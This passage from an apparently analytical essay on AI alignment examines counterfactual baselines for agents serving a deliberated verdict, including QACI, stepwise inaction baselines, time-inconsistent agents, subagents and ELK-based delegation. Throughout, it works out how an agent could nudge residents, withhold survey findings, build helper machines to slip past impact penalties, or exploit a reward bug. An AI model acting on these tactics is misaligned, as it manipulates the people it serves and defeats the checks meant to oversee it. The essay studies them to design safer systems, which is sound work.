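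They might also try again, as Armstrong and Levinstein point out. If a second attempt succeeds at step 1, the baseline world contains a running agent with two chances to nudge, and q could fall to 0.4. A blocked signal would therefore have to disable the machine permanently.

Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest sealing the machine in a box so that people can't see whether it is active. Nobody in the baseline world would then notice that the launch had failed. As with null actions, this works only if nobody expects visible results before the verdict.

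### The judge and the journalist

Suppose the designers tell the agent to work out the verdict as if nobody had switched it on, but the agent has logs and finished work that contradict this. Armstrong's post *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* uses a murder trial to show that such an instruction has several readings. A journalist giving evidence blurts out that the accused, RM, took part in a street brawl, and the judge tells the jury to act as if he hadn't. Taking part would be strong evidence of bad character, which bears on whether RM is guilty, so each juror has to decide how to follow the instruction.

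| Reading | What the juror does | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Assumes there was no brawl for RM, ignores what would have caused him to join it, and keeps all other observations | Only a conspiracy explains what the journalist and the judge said, and a conspiracy suggests that RM is innocent |
| Evidential | Makes the same assumption but keeps the links to its causes as well | The juror must also explain RM's gang tattoo, perhaps by a mad tattooist who marks people in their sleep |
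| Closest world | Also drops the observations that don't fit | The juror needs a measure of which world is closest |
| Closest model | Reasons like a juror who knows little about RM | The right model depends on why the judge gave the instruction |

The causal reading also depends on how the juror arranges causes and effects. RM may have joined the brawl because he was in the gang, or he may have joined the gang by fighting in the brawl. Both accounts fit the evidence, but ignoring the causes of the brawl has different consequences in each.

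Like the juror who infers a conspiracy, an agent that keeps all its records while assuming that nobody switched it on would have to conclude that something else wrote its logs. It would then predict how residents would deliberate in a town where somebody forges machine records. Armstrong's recipe avoids this because the agent uses its records only as evidence about how the town started out. The branch point also removes much of the need for a measure of closeness, because everything before it stays the same.

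A world without the technology is harder to imagine. *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* gives the example of assuming that the dinosaurs died out 55 million years ago. Most people can do this easily, but a palaeontologist would struggle because so much of what they know supports a date of about 66 million. The post suggests that an expert reason with a less expert model, chosen to suit the purpose of the exercise. The purpose of a deliberation is to get a verdict that the agent hasn't influenced, which doesn't require a world where advanced computing is impossible. One commenter remarked that most of the difficulty is in getting a program to find the common-sense model, and the post doesn't explain how to do that.

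### Something else takes its place

A town that wants a machine may buy another if it doesn't get this one. Suppose a rival system also advises the residents, and its advice leaves them equally likely to choose parks or housing.

| Baseline world | q | Agent's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| The town has no system | 0.8 | 5.2 |
| There is an even chance that it buys the rival | 0.65 | 6.1 |
| The town buys the rival | 0.5 | 7.0 |

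The agent's actions don't affect which row applies, so it still gains nothing by nudging the residents. But its values depend on a purchase that never happened and on how another company's product, possibly a deliberate manipulator, would have influenced them.

Designers could try to rule out every such system. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers a related problem, in which researchers want a language model to predict what people would write, not what a powerful AI would. They can describe a world without powerful AIs, but the model conditions only on observations, and no observation can reduce the probability of such an AI to zero.

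A baseline verdict is in a better position here, because its designers can stipulate facts about the baseline world as well as observations. They would still have to define which systems count and explain why nobody in that world has one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests several events that would make powerful AI less likely, including disasters that destroy chip factories, a sharp rise in the price of computing, and a solar flare. The most extreme is a nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough safety researchers alive to keep working for a long time. That might be tolerable if the goal is only a research paper, but in a deliberation about values, the future would depend on the judgement of people who had just survived a nuclear war.

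Copies of the agent cause a similar problem. Suppose the town runs three copies, each copy nudges the residents once, and each copy's baseline leaves out only that copy. Two nudges then remain in every baseline, so q is 0.4 and each copy expects a score of 7.6. Each copy gains only from the other two copies' nudges, so they have a reason to agree that all three will nudge. The designers can prevent this by leaving all the copies out of every baseline.

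The designers could also choose what replaces the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest putting a second source of messages in the box, such as a person or a chatbot, that answers if the AI stays off, so that a message from the box isn't proof that the AI is running. In a deliberation, the substitute would also give the residents the help they were expecting. As with any active default policy, the designers would then be responsible for the substitute's influence.

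### How the worlds drift apart

Even if nothing replaces the agent, small differences grow until the world without it is a different place. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the fundamental challenge of their approach. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. He votes for Alice rather than Bob, partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. They don't think a penalty should count this as a large impact, since many trivial things could have decided such a close election. They therefore compare probabilities, which hardly differ in this case.

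Comparing probabilities helps less with a verdict. Suppose the agent never nudges anyone, and the actual town would at first give the same answer as the town in the baseline world. Each year, there is a 5 per cent chance that some accident separates the two towns so thoroughly that their answers become independent. After twenty years, the answers are still linked with probability 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. If they aren't, they agree only by luck, with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The overall probability of agreement is

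0.36 + 0.64 × 0.68 ≈ 0.79.

The probability of parks is still 0.8 in each town, so the agent's expected score doesn't change. But about one time in five, the agent would build something that the actual residents would have rejected. If the baseline world branched off ten years before the launch, giving the towns thirty years to separate, the probability of agreement would fall to about 0.75.

Not all drift is accidental. Armstrong and Levinstein note that the mere news that an AI had done something could affect economic policy, philosophy and the future development of AI, so deliberators who never hear that news may reason differently about what to value. If the counterfactual world branched off several decades back, the deliberators could even be different people, since small changes in people's lives affect which children are born.

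If designers have a reliable random event at the launch, they also gain little protection by starting the counterfactual earlier, unless the agent had already influenced people during its training or people had already changed their plans because they expected it.

### The conditional fallacy

Philosophers have long defined things by what would happen in circumstances that may not be real. *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* (Shope, 1978) describes one way such definitions go wrong, which is that bringing about the circumstances can change the thing being defined. For example, a definition might say that a person ought to believe whatever an ideally rational version of them would believe. The ideal version would believe that it is ideally rational, but the actual person shouldn't believe that about themselves.

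Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, finds the same mistake in the philosopher Kate Manne's theory that a person has a reason to do something only if talking it through with an ideal adviser would leave them at least somewhat motivated to do it. Hyun imagines Ms. Introvert, who gets lonely without company but finds every conversation exhausting. She hasn't spoken to anyone for a long time, and an old friend is in town. She has an excellent reason to call the friend, but talking it through with an ideal adviser would exhaust her and leave her with no desire to call.

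Manne has a reply to some cases of this kind. Mr. Thirsty is holding a glass of petrol that he believes is gin. He has a reason to find out what is in the glass, but after a full conversation with an informed adviser, he would already know and have no motive to check. Manne suggests a shorter conversation, in which the adviser says only that the glass doesn't contain what he thinks. Hyun accepts this as plausible for Mr. Thirsty, but it can't help Ms. Introvert, because even the shortest conversation exhausts her.

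A baseline verdict can involve the fallacy in the same way. Suppose the actual agent runs on a noisy machine and the residents would like a wall around it. In the baseline world there is no machine, so nobody hears the noise or asks for a wall. If the agent does what the baseline residents want for their own town, it won't build one.

*Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) explains that the philosopher Peter Railton designed his account of a person's good to avoid this problem. He asks what a fully informed and rational version of the person would want the actual person to want in their actual circumstances. *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* discusses a similar proposal by David Sobel, who warns that reasons arising from a person's not being ideal may otherwise "get lost or altered".

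A verdict that ranks outcomes already has something like this form. Deliberators who have no noisy machine, and don't want a wall for themselves, can still rank a town with a noisy machine and a wall above a town with a noisy machine and no wall. So the fallacy is not a decisive objection to a world without the agent, provided that the agent adopts only the deliberators' ranking. It shouldn't adopt their beliefs about their own world, such as the correct belief that no such agent exists there.

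The ranking doesn't help if the agent's absence changes how the deliberators judge. People who have never lived beside the machine may underestimate how much the noise would bother them. Railton's fully informed adviser would know, but informing the deliberators about the actual town brings back the original problem, because the agent affects what happens there and could choose its actions to make the description more persuasive. To prevent this, the deliberators would have to rank every possible outcome without learning which one is actual, which would require them to anticipate situations that nobody in their world had experienced.

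### Question-answer counterfactual intervals

One proposal uses a past that actually happened, before the AI had done anything, and changes only one file in it. Leake and Persson, of the alignment organisation Orthogonal, set out the mathematics of *question-answer counterfactual intervals*, or QACI. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Before the AI starts, its computer generates a large file of random data, say a gigabyte, and sends it to a user. This file is the "question". She spends a day thinking and sends back an "answer". The AI's main program does nothing until the answer arrives.
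2. The AI locates the question. It considers mathematical models of possible universes, together with programs that can pick the file out of a universe and put another file of the same length in its place. Simple and fast programs get more weight.
3. It substitutes a different question, such as a request for a good way of scoring actions.
4. It works out how the day would have gone with the new question and looks for the user's answer. A signature computed from the new question marks this answer, which helps the AI recognise it.
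5. It reads the answer as a piece of mathematics that gives each possible action a score between 0 and 1. It combines the scores from its different hypotheses about the universe, then takes the action it expects to score best.

The AI doesn't have to simulate the day exactly and can act on its best guess. Like Christiano's 2012 proposal, QACI specifies a person by a record of their inputs and outputs. The random file is a label that is very unlikely to occur anywhere else by chance. An attacker could copy it deliberately, so Leake and Persson have the search prefer the candidate closest in time.

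One day is short for a deliberation, but the user's answer can contain another query. She can write down her progress and ask for whatever she would have answered if those notes had been the question. A chain of 365,000 such days would give her a thousand years of work, though each day starts from the same morning and she remembers nothing of the earlier ones and has only her notes from them.

This solves several problems with a world that lacks the agent. The AI was inactive during the interval, so nobody has to imagine that it was never built. The user knows that it is doing nothing because it is waiting for her. The AI can't influence the day, which ended before the AI started. Every query branches off from the same morning and lasts one day, which leaves little time for the worlds to diverge or for anyone to buy a rival system.

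The drawback is a much narrower deliberation. A town's residents can try out an idea for ten years and see how their children like it, while the QACI user can't run even a week-long experiment. She could involve other people, but only those she can reach that day.

She can also tell that her day is hypothetical, because random data would practically never form a readable question. This is the conditional fallacy again, but the design relies on it, since the user has to know what her answer is for. The AI substitutes the question instead of conditioning on a random file that happens to be readable. This matters because, under conditioning, the most likely explanation for the readable file would be that somebody had tampered with the computer.

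Critics have objected that a longer chain of days is more likely to fail. A user might have an accident and never answer, or knock a cup onto the keyboard and have the AI read the resulting text as mathematics. If each day has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, a chain of a million days has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure. One suggested remedy is to ask a thousand slightly different versions of each question and filter out the garbled answers. This would help less against a hostile AI that someone else launched during the interval, which could take over many of the hypothetical days at once.

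Another objection concerns the AI's uncertainty about which universe it is in. Suppose it gives 5 per cent of the weight to hypotheses in which something hostile wrote the answer. If the AI averages the scores across all hypotheses, the hostile hypotheses can affect every decision. One critic suggested drawing a single hypothesis at random, which would give a 95 per cent chance of avoiding the hostile ones. Leake and Persson consider replacing the average with a bargaining rule, to make it harder for some scoring functions to threaten others.

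Critics also doubt that the AI would behave well while it is still working out the answer, because it might take over computers to improve its estimate. Supporters reply that it could guess early on that the user would strongly dislike this, but that guess would have to be good. QACI also specifies only a goal, and nobody yet knows how to build a capable AI that reliably pursues a goal written as a mathematical formula.

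## Inaction counted one step at a time

If the shutdown date moves with the present, designers can let it move at every step. The agent then has a new verdict to serve each time it acts. Write Uₜ for the verdict the deliberators would reach if the agent acted as it really did before step t and took only null actions from t on. With a₀, a₁, … for the agent's actual actions and ∅ for the null action,

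Uₜ = the verdict after (a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, ∅, ∅, ∅, …).

The agent chooses its action at step t using Uₜ and its next action using Uₜ₊₁. This is the stepwise inaction baseline from research on side effects, except that it uses a verdict where that research uses a state.

### What a moving branch point gains and loses

An action at step t comes too late to affect Uₜ, so the agent can't alter the standard it uses to choose that action. The deliberators also live in a world that has only just diverged from the actual one. If the yearly chance of separation is again 5 per cent, deliberators in a baseline that branches off a year before the verdict agree with the actual residents with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.68 ≈ 0.98, compared with 0.79 if it branches off twenty years before.

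The drawback is that each new baseline includes everything the agent did before it. A nudge at step 0 can't affect U₀, but it is part of the history behind U₁, U₂ and U₃. If the agent nudges the town's residents at every step, the probability q that the current verdict is "parks" falls from 0.8 in U₀ to 0.6 in U₁, 0.4 in U₂ and 0.2 in U₃. The meeting is over by step 3, when the agent starts building, so U₃ is what the residents actually said after all three nudges.

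The verdict can drift only through the agent's own actions. If the agent takes the null action at step t, Uₜ and Uₜ₊₁ describe the same world, so a newspaper's campaign for housing, for example, would be in both. An accidental nudge is therefore a by-product of something the agent did for another reason, such as sending a rent report at a council clerk's request.

The amount of drift also depends on how long influence lasts. In the example of Bob and the conspiracy videos, Carroll and colleagues assume that a single null action restores his original outlook, so the deliberator in a stepwise baseline would always be the original Bob. Suppose a nudge loses half its effect every year, and in each baseline the deliberators have ten years without the agent before their verdict. A nudge that initially lowers q by 0.2 would then lower it by only 0.2 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.0002 by the time of the verdict. If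 the deliberators instead meet on a fixed date, the last nudges don't have time to fade, and some influence, such as a change in what the schools teach, may not fade at all.

### Planning for standards the agent doesn't hold yet

Whether the agent exploits the drift depends on how it plans for its later standards. Everitt and colleagues worked this out in 2021 for agents whose reward function can change while they run. Such an agent may carry rocks to a goal under one reward function and then clear them away under the next, a behavior called time-inconsistency (TI).

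In their gridworld, the program that computes the reward pays for rocks by mistake. A user will correct it to pay for diamonds if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change the settings itself by stepping on certain tiles. What happens depends on the agent's design:

- A *standard* agent counts whatever reward the program will pay out later. It sets the program to pay for both rocks and diamonds and collects both.
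- A *TI-considering* agent judges the future by its current reward function and foresees that its later actions will follow later ones. It wants those actions to serve its current goal, so it avoids the user and the tiles and collects rocks.
- A *TI-ignoring* agent also judges the future by its current reward function, but it plans as if it would go on following that function. It has no reason to avoid the user or visit the tiles. The user corrects it, and it collects diamonds as intended.

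All three designs can use stepwise verdicts. Assume that nudges only shift the town's residents from favoring parks to favoring housing, and that building something the verdict doesn't specify earns nothing.

The standard agent tries to maximize its score under U₃, the verdict it will hold when it builds. Each nudge raises that score by 1.2 points, so the agent nudges at steps 0, 1 and 2, for an expected score of 8.8. It would get the same score with no baseline.

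The TI-ignoring agent plans at step 0 to build whatever scores highest under U₀. It expects 5.2 whether or not it nudges, so it is indifferent to nudging. If sending a rent report saves it a little effort, it sends the report. At step 1 it reasons the same way from q = 0.6, and after three such reports q is 0.2.

The TI-considering agent knows that at step 3 it will build whatever U₃ rates highest. A nudge is a loss under U₀ because it makes the agent build housing in some cases where it would have correctly built a park. One nudge lowers the agent's expected score from 5.2 to 0.6 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4. The agent therefore avoids nudging and would give up as much as 0.8 points to prevent an accidental nudge.

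| Agent | What it does about nudges | q at step 3 | Expected score by U₃ | Expected score by U₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sends all three | 0.2 | 8.8 | 2.8 |
| TI-ignoring | Sends any that are convenient | 0.2 to 0.8 | 5.2 to 8.8 | 2.8 to 5.2 |
| TI-considering | Avoids them | 0.8 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The TI-considering agent looks best except when it has information the residents ought to hear. In the earlier flooding example, telling the residents what the survey found would raise q to 0.95. Under U₀, this loses 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 points' worth of housing, so the agent withholds the findings.

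The agent also protects its current verdict, however that verdict came about. Suppose a faulty report is accidentally released at step 0 and q falls to 0.6. At step 1 the agent serves U₁, and a correction would turn some of U₁'s housing verdicts back into parks, losing 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. The agent would have given up 0.8 points to stop the report, but once the report is out, the agent would give up 2 points to avoid correcting it.

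The earlier *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) favoured the TI-considering design. One of its examples is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and submits a command that gives it full marks forever. The paper concluded that an agent's power to change its own goals is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of the change and judges the future by its current goal. That is a good rule if the current goal is right. The 2021 paper more cautiously makes the choice depend on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

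Carroll and colleagues describe an everyday version of this choice. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks for fast food. An assistant that follows her original standard refuses, and one that follows her latest standard places the order. An assistant that maximises her future satisfaction may already have been soothing her worries about her health, because she is easier to satisfy when she worries less. They doubt that there is a definitive rule for deciding which version of Alice the assistant should serve.

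Combining stepwise verdicts with a TI-considering agent seems odd for a deliberation. Designers who want the first verdict to last can instead fix the branch point at step 0. The agent then has no reason to hide the flood survey from the residents, because nothing they learn afterwards can change U₀. The stepwise baseline makes more sense with a TI-ignoring agent, which can pass on the survey and let the verdict improve.

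But that agent allows both good and bad influences, and small influences can add up over a long deliberation. If each action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the verdict, nobody checking a single action would worry about it. After a thousand actions, the probability that none has changed the verdict is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Designers may also get one kind of agent without choosing it. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning tends to produce TI-ignoring agents, while some variants of SARSA, a related method, tend to produce TI-considering ones. Q-learning values each action as if the agent would take the best known action next, whereas SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes next.

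They also suggest a mixed design, in which the agent learns its goal by an uninfluenceable process but is TI-ignoring about changes to that process. In the town example, the agent would pursue U₀ and plan as if the recipe for working it out would never change, so it would have no reason to stop the designers from replacing a recipe that turned out badly. This partly answers the worry that a faulty causal model could lead the agent to explain away every objection, though somebody would still have to notice the fault.

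### Helpers that count as part of the default

The stepwise baseline has another weakness if the agent can build helpers, or subagents. Armstrong argues this for side-effect penalties in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. Once the agent has built a helper, the agent can take null actions forever, so the actual state always matches the stepwise baseline and the penalty is zero. Meanwhile, the helper can pursue the agent's goal without restriction, except that it must leave the agent able to take null actions.

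Krakovna replied in the comments that this leaves out inaction rollouts. A forecast from a world with the helper includes everything the helper will do, unlike a forecast from a world without it, so the agent is penalized for the difference when it creates the helper. In Armstrong's original example the agent received no penalty, but she attributed this to his choice of auxiliary goal, which counted only the agent itself pressing a red button. The helper never went near the button. Designers could add auxiliary goals that any helper would affect, such as reaching any state other than the one before the helper existed.

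Armstrong answered in the comments that this requires a general way to identify a subagent, which he suspects is impossible. He also pointed out that the penalty for creating a subagent has to be larger than the penalty for doing something else useful. The agent incurs no penalty after creating the subagent, and it can design the subagent to disturb the penalised quantities very little, so creating one might still be the option with the smallest penalty.

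Krakovna thought it was enough to recognise the state that preceded the helper. She agreed about comparing penalties, and added that an agent with a helper has in effect switched to an inaction baseline that starts when the helper does. This can be attractive, because on the winding road described earlier, a stepwise penalty with rollouts penalises the agent for every turn of the wheel, but only once if it hands the wheel to a helper.

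*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows most clearly how hard it is to say what counts as a helper. In it, Armstrong replaces the helper with a boulder that the agent could send rolling past the red button. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn, and a machine programmed to go straight isn't clearly different.

The same post shows a danger in Lindner and colleagues' suggestion to forecast with a policy other than inaction. Suppose designers compare the agent's action with a null action but forecast both futures under a safe routine. The agent could program its helper to behave well as long as the agent follows the routine, and to act freely otherwise. Both forecasts then show a well-behaved helper. In reality the agent does nothing, which incurs no penalty and leaves the helper free to act. This trick fails if the forecasts use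 inaction, or the agent's actual policy, because the helper then can't distinguish the forecast from reality.

The stepwise baseline stops only the agent, so a helper can still defeat it, even though a deliberation has no penalty for the agent to escape. Suppose the town's agent spends step 0 building a machine that will nudge the residents at steps 1 and 2. This doesn't affect U₀. In the world used for U₁, the agent is idle from step 1 but its machine still nudges the residents, so q is already 0.4. If the agent really does stay idle from step 1, the actual world is the same as the baseline world, and the baseline gives no protection. If the agent also nudges at steps 1 and 2, the residents receive four nudges, q falls to 0, and the agent expects 10 instead of 8.8.

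A standard agent would build this machine. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to build it to influence the verdict, though it might build a machine for another purpose that happens to influence people. A TI-considering agent that expects its work to change the residents' minds could build a machine that will permanently serve U₀, leaving itself less to decide at later steps.

### Charging for changes to the verdict

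Designers could try Krakovna's repair on the verdict itself. The forecast is already there, since Uₜ is what the deliberators would conclude after a run of null actions. At each step they would charge the agent for the difference its action makes to the next verdict:

charge at step t = c · |qₜ₊₁ − qₜ|,

where qₜ is the probability of parks under Uₜ and c sets the size of the charge.

In the town this works rather well against the standard agent. A nudge lowers q by 0.2 and gains the agent 1.2 points, so any c above 6 makes the penalty larger than the gain. Building the machine that will nudge twice lowers q by 0.4 and gains the agent 2.4 points, but it incurs a penalty of 0.4c in the step when the agent builds it, so the same c deters both. Nobody has to decide whether something is a subagent, because the penalty depends only on how the verdict changes. Using a helper also doesn't reduce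 the penalty compared with nudging by hand, which answers Armstrong's other objection in this example.

However, the necessary charge depends on the stakes. If housing were worth 100 points instead of 10, the agent's expected score would be 100 − 96q, and c would have to exceed 96. Designers can't be expected to know in advance what outcomes are worth, because the deliberation is meant to find that out. A charge large enough for every case would also discourage the agent from sharing any information. With c at 7, reporting the flood would lower the agent's score by 0.15 × 7 = 1.05 points, on top of the 0.9 it loses because parks score less than housing.

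The charge can also miss real changes. Suppose an action disrupts the meeting so much that the residents' answer becomes independent of what it would have been, but is still "parks" with probability 0.8. The charge is zero, though the answer changes about a third of the time (1 − 0.68 = 0.32). To charge for that, designers would have to know how each town's answer with the action is linked to its answer without it, which no records can show.

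Accidents cause more trouble. If a faulty rent report lowers q from 0.8 to 0.6, the agent incurs a penalty of 0.2c, and it incurs another 0.2c if it sends a correction that restores q. The agent in Vika's red-light example has the same problem, since it is penalized for the pedestrian's death when it accelerates and would probably be penalized again for braking.

The obvious remedy is to refund the agent when it reverses its influence. The charge at step t becomes c · (qₜ − qₜ₊₁), which is negative when q rises. Over the three steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

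c · (q₀ − q₁) + c · (q₁ − q₂) + c · (q₂ − q₃) = c · (q₀ − q₃).

Only a comparison with U₀ remains, the verdict in a world where the agent did nothing from the start. If c is exactly 6, the standard agent's expected score is 10 − 6q₃ − 6(0.8 − q₃) = 5.2 whatever it does, the same as if the designers had fixed the branch point at step 0. If c is below 6, the agent still gains by nudging the residents towards housing, and if c is above 6, it gains by nudging them towards parks. Fixing the branch point gives the same protection and doesn't require finding the right value of c.

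## Baselines that do not assume an inactive agent

Each inactive baseline removes one agent from the deliberators' world but leaves everyone else free to act. If someone else wants to manipulate the deliberators, the agent that might have protected them is missing. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) do not assume that the default course of events will turn out well, because it "can involve other sophisticated adversaries manipulating us". They sketch a way to define an agent's values that keeps the agent running.

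### Hostile persuaders in the default world

AI systems can already out-persuade skilled people, at least in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points. Members of the public raised it by 4.7 points and elite debaters by 8.3, though the debaters had researched the issues and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After two four-hour sessions practising against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters raised it by 9.7 points. In the fourth experiment, an AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers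 did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it made. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. People deliberating without help would therefore struggle to filter out falsehoods.

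Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human. Suppose 80 of the invented town's 100 residents favour parks, and a property developer who wants housing has an AI talk to each of them just before they vote. If they respond as the participants did, about 42 will still favour parks, which is no longer a majority. If humans talked to them instead, between 53 and 61 would still favour parks, so parks would win.

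Five to ten months later, the shift produced by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A deliberation that lasts decades could recover from a single conversation, but a persuader can come back or wait until the week of the vote. The participants had also signed up for a paid survey, whereas residents might refuse to talk.

Still, suppose the developer's campaign lowers q, the probability that the residents choose parks, from 0.8 to 0.2, and that the agent, if active, would have warned them. In a baseline world where the agent is inactive, nobody warns them. The agent then expects a score of 8.8 without having nudged anyone, and it follows a verdict that the developer manipulated.

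### Averaging over worlds that looked equally good

A manipulated verdict may look sound to everyone who examines it. Christiano and colleagues imagine someone who watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer whose only aim is to get more paperclips made. Five years later, the viewer decides paperclips are wonderful and devotes himself to making them. Nothing in his deliberation looks wrong, and the outcome is excellent by the values he ends up with.

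Before he watched it, though, he could have seen many other advertisements and had no strong preference among them. Nearly all the versions of him who saw a different one think a life of making paperclips is a bad outcome. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest averaging the verdict over many possible worlds that looked equally good in advance. One manipulated world then carries little weight, and nobody needs to know how the manipulation works or even that it happened. They expect this to help because subtle manipulation is rare unless someone chooses actions very carefully to produce it.

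Suppose the town's agent has ten plans for preparing the land, and the residents find them equally acceptable. Nine of the plans leave q at 0.8, but the tenth includes a series of notices that happens to lower it to 0.2. An agent that served the verdict its own plan produced would choose the tenth plan and expect 8.8. If the verdict is an average over all ten plans, then

q = (9 × 0.8 + 0.2) / 10 = 0.74,

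and the agent expects 10 − 6 × 0.74 = 5.56 whichever plan it takes. It no longer has any reason to prefer the tenth. The agent is active in all ten worlds, so the designers don't need to define a null action.

The plans in the average and their weights have to come from a rule that the agent can't influence. If the agent drew up the list and six of the ten plans were manipulative, q would be 0.44 and the agent would expect 7.36.

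To guard against an outside manipulator, the average also has to cover what that manipulator could have done instead. Suppose the developer had a hundred notices to choose from and only the one he sent would have changed any minds. Averaging over all of them gives a q of 0.794, but this requires the agent to know what else the developer might have sent. A planning agent already predicts the consequences of its own options, but working out someone else's options is harder. It may know only that someone is probably trying to win the residents over to housing. Christiano and colleagues hope that an agent able to predict the effect of such a campaign in general terms could also estimate, in equally general terms, what would have happened otherwise, though they call this plausible but far from certain.

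The AI had an advantage on all ten policy issues that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, so the persuasion they measured doesn't depend on one rare message. If every campaign the developer could run would lower q to 0.5, the average over those campaigns is also 0.5. Averaging cancels the effect of a carefully chosen message, but it doesn't cancel the effect of a persuader who succeeds with almost any message.

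Such a persuader is at least easier to anticipate. Residents can decide in advance that they would rather not deliberate in worlds where they talk to the developer's chatbot, and the average can then exclude those worlds. One suggestion in the discussion of the report is something like a whitelist, where people list the influences they want. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, has pointed out that people form their views through social life, which involves competition, so it may be hard to separate the social influences they want from manipulation by rivals who have AI advisers.

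Christiano and colleagues also give a counterexample to averaging. Suppose people can reason properly only in the kind of air they are used to. In slightly different air they feel fine, but over many years they go mad, too slowly for an observer to notice. An agent that considers many possible atmospheres will find that most lead to madness and that ordinary air is the exception. If ordinary air leaves q at 0.8 and nine other mixtures lower it to 0.3, the average is 0.35. Averaging can't distinguish an unusual condition that people need from one that an adversary has arranged.

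They therefore use the average unless there is a good argument against it, for example that one of the worlds most resembles the conditions people are adapted to. The agent has to recognise which changes are risky, but it doesn't have to understand what the air does to the brain. It can shield people from some of these changes or agree with other AI systems to make changes slowly. This advice is easy to follow for air, but it is less clear which conditions are the familiar ones for a town that used to argue through its newspaper and now argues through chatbots.

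### Deliberation under the agent's protection

In the report's proposal, the deliberators lead ordinary lives while the agent keeps them safe and fed. If their town depends on the agent for water, the agent keeps supplying it.

The proposal assumes a solution to the problem in the report's title. A model might predict that a camera will go on showing a diamond because thieves are about to tamper with the camera. Eliciting its latent knowledge means training it to report the tampering as well as predict the picture. Christiano and colleagues need this only for questions that people already understand, such as whether somebody is alive or has eaten. With honest answers to such questions, the agent's values could come from a chain of delegation:

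1. The agent considers many possible actions and predicts the future that each leads to. These futures contain people whom today's person might trust to decide for her, usually herself a day later.
2. She compares these people by asking the agent what happened to them. If one version of her missed a meal and another ate, she will probably prefer the one who ate.
3. Whoever she picks then chooses a delegate in the same way, and so on for a long time. The agent predicts these later choices, since it can't yet ask the people who make them.
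4. The agent takes the action that it predicts the last delegate would like best.

Today's person can't judge the distant future, but she can tell whether tomorrow's version of her is fit to continue deliberating. Later delegates are supposed to be wiser and to understand things she doesn't.

Small mistakes could add up over a long chain of delegation. Christiano and colleagues answer that people already rely on the same kind of "bucket brigade", because what they do today affects who they become tomorrow. But in ordinary life, nothing searches through thousands of possible futures for the one a person's present self would choose. Such a search may find a future person who looks trustworthy but decides badly. The report mentions this danger of "adverse selection" in a footnote and suggests that people might delegate to a range of possible successors instead of picking one.

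The agent only has to keep people safe, gather resources and influence that would be useful for many purposes, and hand both over when people know what they want. It doesn't have to predict their final opinions in any detail. On the discussion page *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, a reply evidently from an ARC researcher describes the aim as giving people "time/space/safety to figure out what they want". People would decide when and how AI becomes involved in their moral thinking, without competition forcing the decision. This assumes that an agent can protect people and still keep up with rivals that don't, and that people are content for AI systems to do mostly uncontroversial things in the meantime.

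An active agent might still find it easier to make future people happy with very little than to gather the resources they would want. Christiano and colleagues try to prevent this by having people in one possible future judge a different one, using the agent's predictions. Suppose one plan builds the town good parks and another persuades the residents to love a vacant lot. Both plans do well if the residents under each plan rate their own town, but the persuasion doesn't improve the second plan's rating if outsiders rate both. The report lists as one serious complication that the outsiders' preferences may differ from those of anyone in the town they are judging.

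### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai asked how this version improves on Christiano's 2012 proposal, in which a simulated person reflects in a virtual environment. Christiano replied that an AI capable of gaining power might not be able to reason about such an abstract definition, as Dai had worried at the time. A smaller concern was that hypothetical people in such strange conditions might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. The new version relies on easy predictions about ordinary people and on predictions that any power-seeking AI would have to make anyway. People living beside a machine that never works might well suspect that they exist only in the agent's reasoning. Ideally, the deliberators couldn't be told apart from real people, so none of them would conclude this.

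Dai doubted that the predictions would be so easy. A long chain of delegation could end with people in a very improbable future, while an AI that wants power only needs to predict probable futures. Christiano answered that the delegates should be very similar to the people who will actually exist. The agent would reason about them in general terms rather than try to predict what they say.

Dai also asked how anyone would get the last delegate's opinion about what the agent should do today, when she is busy with her own life. The designers could copy her into a virtual room and explain the situation, but then, as in the 2012 version, she would know that she was not in the real world.

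Christiano proposed asking each person only what she wants from her own future. Suppose the agent neglects to buy land in its first year, and in the tenth year the residents ask for a park. The agent predicts that it will have to disappoint them, so it considers a different first year, in which it buys the land. The residents never have to judge that first year, and they don't know that their request will lead the agent to reject the future they live in.

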